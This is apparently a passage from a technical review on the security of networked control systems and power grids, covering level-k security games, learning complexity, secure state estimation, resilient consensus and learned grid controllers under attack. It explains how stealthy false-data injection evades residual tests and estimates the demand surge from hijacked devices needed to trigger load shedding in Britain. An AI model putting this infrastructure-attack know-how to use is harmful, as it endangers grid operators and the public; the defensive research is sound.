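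The loss from a wrong guess can be much larger. *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (Nguyen, Zhu and Teixeira, 2025) simulates a ten-node network in which the attacker falsifies the signals sent from three nodes and the defender monitors up to three. A level-1 defender, prepared for the attack that would most hurt a randomly placed set of monitors, expected a loss of 16, but an attacker who anticipated the new monitor positions could cause a disruption of 408. Further levels of reasoning did not reliably reduce the disruption, which was 390 for a level-2 defender and 713 for a level-3 defender. A defender who guarded against all 120 possible attack sets limited it to 316. A level-17 defender reached the same solution after preparing for only 17 attack sets, so the hierarchy can also be used to find the worst-case defence.

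The model's starting point, its level-0 rules, is also an assumption, as *Cyber-Physical Security* (2013) acknowledges. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) places an attack program that learns from its own successes at level 0, because it adapts without reasoning about the defender. But a defender that learns can be predictable too. In *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025), an attacker who knows the defender's learning rule can calculate how the defender will play and treat that behavior as part of the environment.

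Defenders can try to work out the attacker's level during the attack. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) simulated two pursuers chasing an evader of unknown level. They trained nine pursuit policies, each to beat one level of evader. Using the matching policy from the start raised the win rate by 32% on average.

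When the pursuers had to infer the level during the chase, however, a selector trained to maximise reward scored 11% higher than the better of two selectors that estimated the level and then chose the matching policy. If several levels are plausible, a policy that does reasonably well against all of them can beat the one that suits the most likely level. Switching policies during a chase also puts the pursuers in situations that the matching policy never trained on. Even revealing the true level didn't help enough if it came late. The reward-trained selector was tested on the same nine levels it trained on, so its success is little evidence of how it would perform against other kinds of attacker.

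*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) bounds the defender's loss with an expression that includes the error in the defender's belief about the attacker. Such a bound is useful only if the defender can say how wrong the belief might be, which is hard when nobody has seen the attacker before.

It is safer to use a guess only to choose among controllers that already meet a worst-case limit. Suppose the worst-case gain in the running example must not exceed 2. Of the controllers that meet this limit, the one with the lowest cost under random noise has k = 0.86. Its cost is 1.97 per step, compared with 1.95 for the optimum without the limit and 2.08 for the game solution that guarantees the same limit. Lee and colleagues note that for larger plants, controllers that combine the two goals in this way are often complicated to compute.

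The calculation also needs the plant's parameters. If the designer knows only that a lies between 1.0 and 1.4, a feedback gain k of 0.79 still stabilises every possible plant. But keeping the worst-case gain below 2 for all of them requires k to be at least 1.17, which gives a cost of 2.37 per step on the true plant. Guarding against the opponent adds about 0.01 to the cost when the plant is known and about 0.42 when it is not.

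## How the difficulty grows with the size of the system

The requirements worked out so far are for a plant with one state. A larger plant can need more data, computation and communication, and the three can grow at very different rates. For example, on a plant with one input and 1,000 states, DeePC with a past of 1,000 steps and a future of 20 needs at least 4,039 samples, which is manageable. But each command takes tens of billions of operations with a direct solver, and every sensor has to report to one computer at every step. Controllers that receive data only from their neighbours avoid that traffic, but they can be much harder to design.

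### How much data a larger plant needs

How much data a learner needs depends on how noise and inputs reach the system's states, as well as on the number of states. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, showed that the number of samples needed to identify the plant grows only polynomially with the number of states if noise or inputs reach every state directly, but can grow exponentially if signals have to pass from one state to the next along a chain. In their worst case, each extra state multiplies the minimum number of samples by four, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

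Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, proved a similar result for a learner that only wants to stabilise the plant. In their example the command enters at the last state of a chain, and each link multiplies it by a factor μ below 1. The first state, which needs stabilising, follows

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) ± μ x₂(t) + w(t),

and the learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. A controller designed for the wrong sign cannot stabilise the plant. With ten states and μ = 0.5, a command of 1 has shrunk to 0.002 when it reaches x₂, so the learner must find the sign of an effect of about 0.001 in noise with a standard deviation of 1.

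The general bound uses the controllability index κ, the number of steps the commands need before they can steer the state anywhere. To stabilise every plant in the class with a failure probability of at most δ, the number of samples N and the mean squared input σ² must satisfy

N σ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1−μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ)).

The table gives the minimum for μ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and δ = 5%.

| Controllability index κ | Minimum number of samples |
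|---|---|
| 3 | 15 |
| 5 | 243 |
| 10 | 249,000 |
| 20 | 261 billion |

If the actuator could deliver commands a hundred times larger, the number of samples needed would fall from 249,000 to about 25. The bound describes the hardest plant in the class. In the example, noise enters only at x₁, and nobody had settled whether stabilisation can be this hard when noise enters every state.

Weak links between states hide information, but strong links can be a problem too. Tsiamis and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret that grows exponentially with the size of the system, even with noise in every state. Their example includes a chain of integrators, in which each state keeps adding up the one before it. Any probing signal grows as it moves along the chain, so experiments add more to the regret.

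As long as the links are not arbitrarily weak, the amount of data required grows at most exponentially with κ, not with the number of states. A plant with thousands of states is therefore easy to learn in this sense if it has enough actuators to keep κ small. Short paths from the actuators to the states are not enough, because κ is at least the number of states divided by the number of inputs. In simulations by Tsiamis and Pappas, placing an actuator at every second state of a chain turned apparently exponential growth into polynomial growth. Adding one in the middle did not, because each half of the chain was still long.

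A learner can also learn only the unstable part of the plant, as the methods of Hu, Zhang and colleagues do. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) takes this approach and avoids a requirement that grows with the square of the number of states. For 1,000 states, ten inputs and three unstable directions, the dominant terms in the requirement fall from 10 million to about 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the method also needs samples from the adjoint system, which has the transposed matrix, and a running plant doesn't supply these directly.

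*Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) finds that when sensors measure only part of the state, the amount of data required need not depend on the number of states. The method learns only the unstable part of the system, which can fail if the stable part can respond too strongly to commands. In that case, for every controller there is some stable part that makes the loop unstable, even with a perfect model of the unstable part. Learning some of the stable part as well solves this problem but takes more data.

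Attacks during learning increase the amount of data required. In Kim and Lavaei's defence-filter method, one term in the required length of the data record is proportional to 1/(1 − p)^(s−1), where p is the chance of an attack at each step and s is the number of recent steps whose attacks the analysis treats separately. With s = 9, this factor is 2.3 when p is 10% and 60 when p is 40%. The term also grows with the number of inputs and the number of channels open to the attacker.

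### Finding the compromised sensors

A defender with an exact model needs no training data to find compromised sensors, but may need an enormous amount of computation. The obvious method is to guess which sensors are compromised, check whether the remaining readings are consistent with a single state, and, if not, try another set. For three compromised sensors among the 34 readings of the 14-node grid mentioned earlier, there are 5,984 sets to try. For ten among 300 readings, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, and checking them all at a million sets a second would take about 44,000 years.

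Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* that secure state reconstruction is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof uses a plant whose state never changes, so each sensor keeps reporting the same combination of the unknown state variables, and longer observation adds no information. Checking sparse observability, the condition for recovering the state at all, is coNP-complete, so it also has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

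Most plants change over time, and this can make the problem easy. Mao and colleagues split the state into parts, one for each eigenvalue of A. Each sensor that can observe a part produces an estimate of it from its readings over time. If at most s sensors are compromised and at least 2s + 1 can observe each part, then at least s + 1 of the estimates are correct, and a majority vote recovers the true value. With ten compromised sensors among 300, it is enough for 21 sensors to observe each part, and there is no need to search through sets of sensors.

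The vote is exact for a known linear plant without noise. In the earlier example of a car with two position sensors and ten speed sensors, it can't tolerate one compromised sensor, because that takes three sensors that see the starting position and only two do. Mao and colleagues proved that this voting condition is equivalent to sparse observability when no eigenvalue has more than one independent eigenvector, so in that case the fast method works whenever any method does.

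For other plants, the defender can use a convex relaxation, which minimises the total size of the disagreements between the sensor reports and the estimated state, rather than the number of sensors that disagree. A standard solver can do this quickly. Suppose three sensors measure x, x and 3x, the true x is 0, and an attacker changes the third report to 30. The full search finds x = 0, where only the third sensor disagrees. In the relaxation, the total disagreement is 30 at x = 0 but 20 at x = 10, so the solver wrongly picks x = 10.

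Without noise, the relaxation is guaranteed to be exact if every change in the state affects any s sensors less in total than it affects the remaining sensors. In the example, a change of 1 in x changes the third reading by 3 and the other two by a total of 2, so the condition fails. Rescaling the third reading would fix this case, but in a plant with many state variables, a scaling that makes the condition hold for one direction of change can make it fail for another.

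Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, kept the exact problem and made the search smarter. Their algorithm alternates between two solvers:

1. A logic solver proposes a set of compromised sensors that is consistent with everything learned so far.
2. A second solver fits a state to the remaining sensors by least squares. If the fit is good enough, the search ends.
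3. Otherwise it looks for a small group of sensors that cannot all be right, and reports that at least one of them is compromised. The logic solver can then skip every guess that trusts the whole group.

On a simulated plant with 60 sensors, finding small groups of conflicting sensors cut the number of rounds by a factor of 50 on average, compared with ruling out one guess at a time. Shoukry and colleagues ran tests with up to 150 states or 150 sensors, and the convex relaxation gave wrong answers in several of them. Their algorithm is exact without noise, and its error is bounded when the noise is bounded. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* uses the same kind of search and still finds the optimal solution. The worst case remains combinatorial. For three compromised sensors among 34, the proven limit is 278,256 rounds, far more than the 5,984 sets a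 plain search would check. The search has been fast in typical cases, but an attacker can look for a slow one.

If too many sensors are compromised, several states fit the readings and no method can pick the right one. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, look for a command that is safe for all of them. In one of their simulations, five of 11 sensors were compromised and each part of the state could be observed from nine sensors, which leaves up to two candidate values per part. The maximum number of combinations is therefore 16 for a state with four parts and about 10¹² for one with 40.

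Tan and colleagues' fast filter takes the most dangerous candidate for each part separately and adds up the effects, so it doesn't have to consider combinations of candidates. Suppose a pressure is the sum of two parts, the first either 1 or 5 and the second either 2 or 6, and the pair 5 and 6 would require more compromised sensors than the attacker has. The exact filter guards against a pressure of 7, while the fast one guards against 11. In the simulation, both kept the plant safe, but the fast filter changed the original commands somewhat more. Both filters assume a known plant and no measurement noise.

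### Decisions by several controllers

Sending every reading to one computer may be too slow, or the owners of different parts may refuse to share their readings. Several controllers then have to act on different information, which makes planning much harder even when the model is known.

Computer scientists study how the difficulty grows using a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. A single controller that sees the whole state can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the problem is NEXP-complete when two or more controllers share a goal but each sees only its own observations. Every algorithm for this version needs more than polynomial time in the worst case, a conclusion that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. The result assumes a known model, a fixed number of steps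 no larger than the number of states, and no free communication during operation.

The difficulty grows partly because the number of possible plans grows. Suppose a controller gets one of two observations at each step and chooses between two actions. Its plan must specify an action for every possible history of observations. Over five steps there are 31 such histories, so there are 2³¹ possible plans, or about two billion. Two such controllers have 2⁶² pairs of plans, about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, and changing one controller's plan can change which plan is best for the other.

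If the controllers could share all their observations instantly and freely, they could act as a single controller. The problem would then be much easier, and easiest if their combined observations revealed the whole state. Communication can therefore reduce computation, but it also adds links that an attacker can tamper with.

An attacker adds a different difficulty, which depends on the attacker's aims. If the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, and both see the state, repeatedly updating the value of each state approximates the solution of the game in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. Real attackers may have other aims, such as stealing electricity without causing a blackout. For such games, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in 2022 that computing even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard when policies depend only on the current state. PPAD is a class of problems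 that always have a solution but have no known fast general method. The result holds even for two players who take turns, and even for a weak form of equilibrium that is easy to compute in one-shot games. If policies may also change over time, this weak form can be learned in polynomial time.

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the number of components. A system of 40 on-off switches has about 10¹² states, so even the easy kind of game is impractical to solve if the algorithm has to list them all.

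### Agreement among neighbours, some of them hostile

Some tasks only require the devices, or nodes, to agree on a number, such as an estimate of a temperature. In ordinary consensus, each node repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. If one hostile node keeps reporting 100, the values of all the others will eventually approach 100.

In resilient consensus, each node first discards up to F neighbouring values above its own, starting with the highest, and up to F below its own, starting with the lowest. It then averages what is left. LeBlanc and colleagues gave the exact condition for this to work in 2013. Call a node of a set an outlet if it has at least F + 1 neighbours outside the set. The honest nodes reach agreement for every placement of up to F hostile nodes if and only if, for every two non-empty sets of nodes with no node in common, at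 least one of these is true:

- every node in the first set is an outlet;
- every node in the second set is an outlet;
- the two sets together contain at least F + 1 outlets.

This assumes a fixed network in which a hostile node sends the same value to all its neighbours. The condition is stricter if the node can send different values to different neighbours.

Four nodes that are all linked to one another satisfy the condition for F = 1, because the smaller of any two separate sets has at most two nodes, and each of those has at least two neighbours outside the set. Suppose three honest nodes start at 0, 4 and 10, and the fourth always reports 100. The first honest node discards 100 and averages 0, 4 and 10. The other two discard 0 and 100 and average 4 and 10. The honest values become 4.67, 7 and 7, and then converge to 7. If the hostile node reports −100 instead, they converge to 2. The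 result stays between the honest starting values, but the attacker can shift it away from their average of 4.67.

If the four nodes form a ring, with two adjacent nodes at 0 and the other two at 10, each node has only one neighbour with a different value, and discards that value as extreme. The values therefore never change, even though no node is hostile.

Adding links does not always fix this. For example, a network could have two groups of 50 nodes, with every node linked to all the others in its group and to one partner in the other group. Each node then has 50 neighbours, but the two groups can still get stuck in the same way.

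The method needs little computation, since each node only sorts and averages a few numbers, but checking a large network can need a lot. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram proved that determining this kind of robustness for an arbitrary network is coNP-complete. Building a suitable network is easier than checking one. An engineer can start with the four linked nodes above and add any number of nodes, linking each new one to three existing ones, and the condition for F = 1 continues to hold. A network of 1,000 nodes built this way has 2,994 links, compared with 499,500 if every pair were linked. It still tolerates only one hostile node, so the fraction of nodes that can be hostile shrinks as the network grows.

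### Proving that a neural-network controller is safe

Checking a neural-network controller in a closed loop is harder than checking the network alone, because errors in the calculated ranges carry over into the next step. In the earlier example, x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the command −0.79x lies between −0.869 and −0.711. Ignoring noise, software that treats the state and command as independent calculates a range of 0.211 to 0.609 for the next state, while the true range is 0.369 to 0.451. The width of the calculated range nearly doubles at every step and reaches about 195 after ten steps, while the true range shrinks almost to zero.

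Reachability tools for neural controllers represent the command as a formula in the system's state, with a bound on the formula's error. This works well over a small range of states. Over a larger range, many neurons may switch on or off, and the tool has to loosen the bound or examine cases separately. If 100 neurons could each be on or off, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such a network is NP-complete, even without the plant it controls.

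Cutting the region of starting states into small boxes leaves fewer neurons undecided, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten intervals per variable and a millisecond per box, checking a plant with four state variables takes ten seconds, and checking one with 12 takes about 32 years. Good tools split only where necessary and do far better than this on many problems. One of the standard closed-loop benchmarks, from the yearly ARCH-COMP competition, is to show that a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables reaches the right height within a few seconds from a limited set of starting states. Verifiers can handle far larger networks when they only consider small changes to a single image, but a proof about a controller must hold over a region of states and across many steps.

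A proof of this kind also assumes that the plant's equations are known. If they come from data, the tool has to carry the model error through every step too, so the ranges widen faster.

### What structure can save

The exponential results describe worst cases, and engineers can object that real systems are built differently. Most devices affect only a few others directly, and disturbances often fade with distance. This fading occurs in a long line of plants like the running example, where each has the gain 0.79 and is also pushed by 0.2 times the state of the plant on its left. A constant push of 1 on one plant moves it by 1.7, its right-hand neighbour by 0.57, the next plant by 0.19, and the plant five places away by less than 0.01.

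Zhou and Matias (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Response Decay for Near-Optimal Distributed LQR via System Level Synthesis*, proved that the best centralised controller has this property in a broad class of linear networks. After a disturbance at one node, the response at distance d after t steps is at most

C ρ^(t + c·max(d − vt, 0)),

where ρ is below 1 and v is the largest distance that a direct coupling spans. The first term in the exponent makes the response fade with time, and the second makes it fade with distance at places the disturbance has barely had time to reach.

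A controller can therefore ignore distant nodes and old signals with little loss in performance. If the number of nodes within a given distance grows only polynomially with that distance, as on a flat grid, the communication range and memory needed for a given loss per node do not depend on the size of the network. They grow only logarithmically with the required accuracy. In the line of plants, a controller needs signals from about four more plants to make the ignored effects a hundred times smaller, whether the line has ten plants or ten thousand.

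The guarantee assumes a known model and measurements of the full state. It also assumes that, as the network grows, the plant does not become harder to stabilise and growing deviations do not become harder to detect from the cost. This second condition matters because a network with purely local links can still be very hard to control from one end, as in the chains of Tsiamis and colleagues.

Learning can also require less data when few variables directly influence each one. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) bounds the number of samples needed to learn which variables influence which. The bound grows roughly with the square of the largest number of direct influences on a variable, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate variables. If the largest number of direct influences stays the same, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles the main term.

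*From Dissipativity Property to Data-Driven GAS Certificate of Degree-One Homogeneous Networks* (2025) proves stability from data by certifying each subsystem separately and then combining the results. The amount of data needed grows linearly with the number of subsystems, instead of exponentially as it does when the whole network is treated at once. It still grows exponentially with the size of each subsystem. In *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), this growth is exponential in twice the combined dimension of a subsystem's state and the inputs it receives from its neighbours. The method therefore suits many small subsystems better than a few large ones, and it fails if an attacker changes one subsystem so that its certificate no longer holds.

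An attacker at the boundary between two pieces can undo much of the benefit. Suppose each controller in the line receives its left neighbour's state and cancels the resulting push. If the neighbour stays at 0 but reports 100, the controller cancels a push that doesn't exist and drives its own plant to −34. The plants further right receive accurate reports and can cancel the effect, so the damage stays local. But the damage at the boundary has no limit, because the attacker can make the false report arbitrarily large.

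The controller can limit the damage by rejecting impossible reports. If the neighbour's true state always stays between −10 and 10, the worst case is a true state of 10 reported as −10, which moves the plant by 6.8. Ignoring all reports lowers the worst case to 3.4, but the controller then can't compensate for the movements of honest neighbours either. If it had other sources for the neighbour's state, it could outvote a false report, but in a line of plants there may be none. Tolerating even one hostile neighbour can therefore require the extra sensors and links that the local design was meant to avoid.

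## Power grids

A power grid has mostly local links, and engineers know the equations that govern it. Lines, generators and customers meet at junctions called buses. At each bus i, the power generated minus the power consumed, Pᵢ, must equal the power that flows away along the lines:

Pᵢ = Uᵢ Σⱼ Uⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Here Uᵢ is the voltage at bus i, θᵢⱼ is the difference in phase angle between the alternating voltages at buses i and j, and Gᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ describe the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which does no net work but strongly affects voltage.

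Engineers mostly lack the numbers to put into the model. Recorded line parameters can be out of date, and maintenance and outages change the switch positions, which determine the terms in the power-flow equations. Nobody knows which devices customers will turn on next. Solar panels and batteries connect through inverters, whose behaviour depends on control software that manufacturers often keep secret. Outsiders know even less. Maksud and Lakshminarayana note in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025) that British distribution companies typically don't publish models of their networks, so researchers have to piece them together from planning documents.

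Researchers are training agents to make several kinds of decisions. Voltage control adjusts inverters, capacitors and transformers so that every customer gets an acceptable voltage. Topology switching reroutes power by disconnecting lines, or by splitting a substation so that its lines no longer all meet at one point. Dispatch changes the output of generators, and battery control decides when to charge and discharge. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that switching costs almost nothing, while dispatch means paying producers, but that finding the best combination of switches is NP-hard.

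All the learned agents described below ran in simulators. Tjhay and colleagues envision a control room where an agent would only recommend actions, and a human dispatcher would accept them, ask for an explanation or look for alternatives. Unlike these agents, state estimation is a routine part of grid monitoring, and a learned agent would probably depend on its results.

### False data that pass the residual test

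Control centres estimate the state of the grid from meter readings. The usual simplification, called the DC model, treats voltages as fixed and the flow on each line as proportional to the difference between the angles at its ends. The readings z then depend on the unknown angles x through

z = Hx + e,

where H describes the grid and its meters, and e is meter error. The estimate is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, a least-squares fit in which the matrix W gives precise meters more weight. An alarm goes off if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large.

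Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this test has a blind spot. Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any vector c. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly what it was before. A lower alarm threshold doesn't help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual.

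A grid of three buses joined in a triangle by identical lines illustrates this. In suitable units, the flow on each line equals the difference between the voltage angles at its ends. With angles of 0, −0.10 and −0.20, the flows are 0.10 from bus 1 to bus 2, 0.20 from bus 1 to bus 3, and 0.10 from bus 2 to bus 3. The true flow from bus 1 to bus 2 plus the true flow from bus 2 to bus 3 always equals the true flow from bus 1 to bus 3.

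An attacker who changes the readings to 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05 preserves this balance, so the residual stays at zero while the estimated angle at bus 2 becomes −0.15. If the attacker changes only the first reading, by 0.05, the flows no longer balance. Least squares with equal weights spreads the discrepancy evenly over the three meters, which leaves a residual of length 0.05/√3 ≈ 0.029.

The consistent false readings also imply that customers at bus 2 consume 0.10, when they actually consume nothing. If the operator also measures the net power at every bus, the attacker has to falsify all three of those readings, for a total of five meters out of six. In large grids, the attacker has to falsify a smaller share of the meters, because each bus has only a few neighbours. On a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually had to falsify 10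 meters to set one chosen angle to a false value.

The attacker still needs to know H, which depends on the current switch positions. These change often, and normally only the control centre knows them. Many meters are in guarded substations, so the attacker must either get to them or alter the readings on their way to the estimator. The result also depends on the DC model, which becomes inaccurate for large grids. Experienced operators may notice that something is wrong, but an agent that acts on the estimate without human approval would remove that check.

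One defence is to protect a basic set of meters, chosen so that their readings alone determine the state, with one meter for each unknown angle. An attack that leaves all of these readings unchanged must have c = 0. In the triangle, protecting the meters on the two lines from bus 1 is enough, since those two flows determine both unknown angles and any false reading on the third line then shows up. With 300 buses and one reference angle, the basic set has 299 meters, about a quarter of the total. The operator also has to protect the reports of switch positions, because a false report would put the wrong H into the estimator.

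Another defence uses the order of the readings in time, which the residual test ignores. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2011), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, studied a 14-bus grid on which an attacker can pass the residual test by altering four meters. They proved that a monitor that also uses the generators' equations of motion always detects an attack on the meters if one angle is measured exactly. This defence requires a known linear model of those motions, and the proof leaves out noise. Control centres long relied on the residual test partly because such a model was hard to obtain and communication links were too slow for continuous measurements.

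### Learned controllers with false readings

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) tested whether adversarial training protects a voltage controller. The simulated distribution network had 123 buses and 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the controller chose settings for inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries to keep every voltage within 5% of its nominal value. The attacker knew the controller's neural network and could shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal value, which is enough to make an acceptable voltage look unacceptable, or the reverse.

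| Training | Violations without attack | Under a single-step attack | Under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Against single-step attacks | not reported | 0 | 257 |
| Against 20-step attacks | not reported | 0 | 0 |

The figures are totals over 50 simulated days. Training against attacks did not hurt normal performance, and rewards without an attack were slightly better. Reward was a poor guide to safety. The single-step attack lowered the ordinary agent's reward more than the 20-step attack did, but caused far fewer voltage violations.

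The zeros are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy for the trained agents. The ordinary agent was a weak baseline, since it broke the limits 650 times even without an attack, and the test attacks came from the same two methods as the training attacks. Mistakes in voltage control also have little lasting effect, because a bad setting in one hour affects the next mainly through the charge left in the batteries. On the other hand, the false readings did not have to satisfy the network equations, so a state estimator might have caught many of them.

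Switching decisions can do more lasting damage. Tjhay and colleagues tampered with the inputs of a published switching agent on a simulated 14-bus grid, in 35 runs of up to four weeks each, and compared three sources of error:

- Random faults set a reading to zero or multiplied it by a random factor, for half an hour on average.
- A gradient attack changed readings by up to 10% at every step, in the direction that made the agent's best action look worse.
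- A learned attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, chose when to strike. It could replace up to three readings with zero or a huge number, or use changes of up to 10% to steer the agent towards a particular action.

The agent kept more than 90% of its total reward and survival time under the gradient attack and all but the most frequent random faults, but less than 30% of each under the learned attacker. The learned attacker changed 53 decisions per 1,000 steps, compared with fewer than two for the gradient attack. The grid also recovered more slowly under the learned attacker. It took almost four days on average to move from its furthest point from the undisturbed state to its closest point afterwards, compared with a little over a day under random faults.

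This experiment probably overstates the danger to a real control room, because a check on the readings should catch a sudden zero or an absurdly large number, and a dispatcher might reject the resulting advice. It also doesn't separate the effect of good timing from that of cruder errors. Still, it is a reason for caution about the voltage controller, which Chung and Zhang did not test against a learned attacker.

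### When the attacker disconnects lines

An attacker can also change the grid itself while the readings stay correct. Most research on learned switching under such attacks uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. In 2019, RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Every five minutes, an agent sees the state of the grid and can usually reconfigure one substation and one line. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and its power shifts to other lines. The run ends if any customer or generator is cut off. Some editions since 2020 have included an opponent that disconnects lines without warning.

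Van der Sar and colleagues compared agents on the 14-bus grid with and without such an opponent. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The greedy agent uses no learning and instead simulates each permitted action, then picks the one that minimises the highest load on any line. The table shows the average share of a four-week run that each agent survived.

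| Agent | Without line attacks | With line attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Greedy search | 100% | 9.0% |
| PPO, trained without attacks | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| PPO, trained with attacks | 57.9% | 5.7% |

No agent completed a run with attacks. Training PPO against the opponent improved its performance under attack by one percentage point but lowered its performance in normal operation by 29 points. Combining the best design choices from many experiments raised survival under attack to 8.6%, still below the greedy search. The search takes about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 for PPO. It also uses the simulator as an exact model of the grid, whereas a real operator's model would have errors.

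These results may reflect the opponent as much as the agents. Van der Sar and colleagues cite a study that found that losing certain lines makes this grid almost inoperable, and they suggest repeating the tests with a more balanced opponent. Training against an opponent has appeared to work better on an easier problem, a grid with five substations. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) reports that it helped agents reduce power losses while keeping the grid stable.

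Larger grids are harder still, but how much of the difficulty comes from size is unclear. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) ran agents on three grids in week-long runs of 2,017 steps. Their own agent uses a neural network to predict how heavily each action would load the lines, then chooses from a shortlist of the safest actions.

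| | 14 substations | 36 substations | 118 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 209 | 66,978 | 73,357 |
| Line attacks | no | no | up to three lines per step |
| Steps survived by PPO | 1,679 | 1,391 | 113 |
| Steps survived with the shortlist | 2,017 | 1,774 | 435 |
| Steps survived by a specialised competition agent | not tested | not tested | 718 |

PPO's survival time falls from almost six days on the smallest grid to nine hours on the largest. Dogoulis and Cordy warn against comparing across grids, because the largest is also the only one with line attacks and has more wind and solar power. The number of actions can't explain most of the drop, since survival time falls by 17% between the first two grids, where the number of actions grows 320-fold, and by 92% between the last two, where it grows by only 10%.

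PPO survived about 380 steps on the attacked 14-bus grid, more than three times as many as on the attacked 118-bus grid. This is weak evidence that both grid size and attacks matter, because the opponents and training also differed. A fair test would use the same kind of opponent on all three grids.

In the 2022 competition, an agent could place highly without learning. The winning entry combined learning with a search through simulated futures, but the runner-up used brute-force search after its developers had failed to do better with reinforcement learning, and the third-placed agent used no learning.

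### Attacks through many small devices

An attacker can disturb a grid without entering a control centre or a substation. Air conditioners, car chargers and home batteries increasingly connect to the internet, and someone who controls enough of them can change demand suddenly. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. In Britain the normal frequency is 50 hertz, the statutory lower limit is 49.5, and automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers at 48.8. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) showed that sudden changes in demand can also overload lines and set off cascading failures.

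Maksud and Lakshminarayana estimated how much power such an attack would need, using the British system operator's published model of its grid, with a total demand of about 40,000 MW. They simulated suddenly switching on extra demand near London, then repeated the simulation with 500 MW of batteries that respond to frequency. The batteries reached full power when the frequency deviated by 0.5 hertz or, in a more sensitive mode, by 0.2 hertz.

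| Batteries | Extra demand to reach 49.8 Hz | To reach 49.5 Hz | To reach 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 660 MW | 900 MW | 1,027 MW |
| 500 MW, full power at 0.5 Hz | 679 MW | 972 MW | 1,541 MW |
| 500 MW, full power at 0.2 Hz | 1,027 MW | 1,376 MW | 1,541 MW |

Without batteries, a demand increase equal to 2.6% of the national total was enough to trigger disconnections. In either mode, the batteries raised that threshold by about as much as their own power. Exceeding the threshold did not cause a national blackout. The frequency recovered after automatic equipment shed 5% of the load, reaching 49.89 hertz in the case without batteries.

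*Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (2021), assumes that an air conditioner draws 2 kW.

Increasing demand by 1,027 MW would take about 514,000 air conditioners, at about 2 kW each, all switched on together from idle. The Mirai botnet grew to 600,000 hijacked devices, but most were cameras and routers, which use very little power.

The real threshold is probably higher than the model's figures without batteries. According to Help Net Security, Britain's system can suddenly lose 1,320 MW of supply and stay within the statutory limits, whereas the model exceeded them at 900 MW. With 500 MW of sensitive batteries, the model's limit rises to 1,376 MW, close to the official figure. Other grids can differ much more. *Exploring the Effects of Load Altering Attacks on Load Frequency Control* (2025) reports simulations in which the frequency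 still returned to normal after demand rose across all areas by 16% suddenly or 17% gradually. The power an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the grid's reserves and on what counts as success.

Good timing can reduce the size of the disturbance an attacker needs. In the running example with k = 2.1, an alternating sensor error did far more harm than a constant one of the same size. Switching devices on and off in step with a grid's natural oscillation could similarly amplify that oscillation. The attacker would need to measure the frequency and control the devices with little delay.

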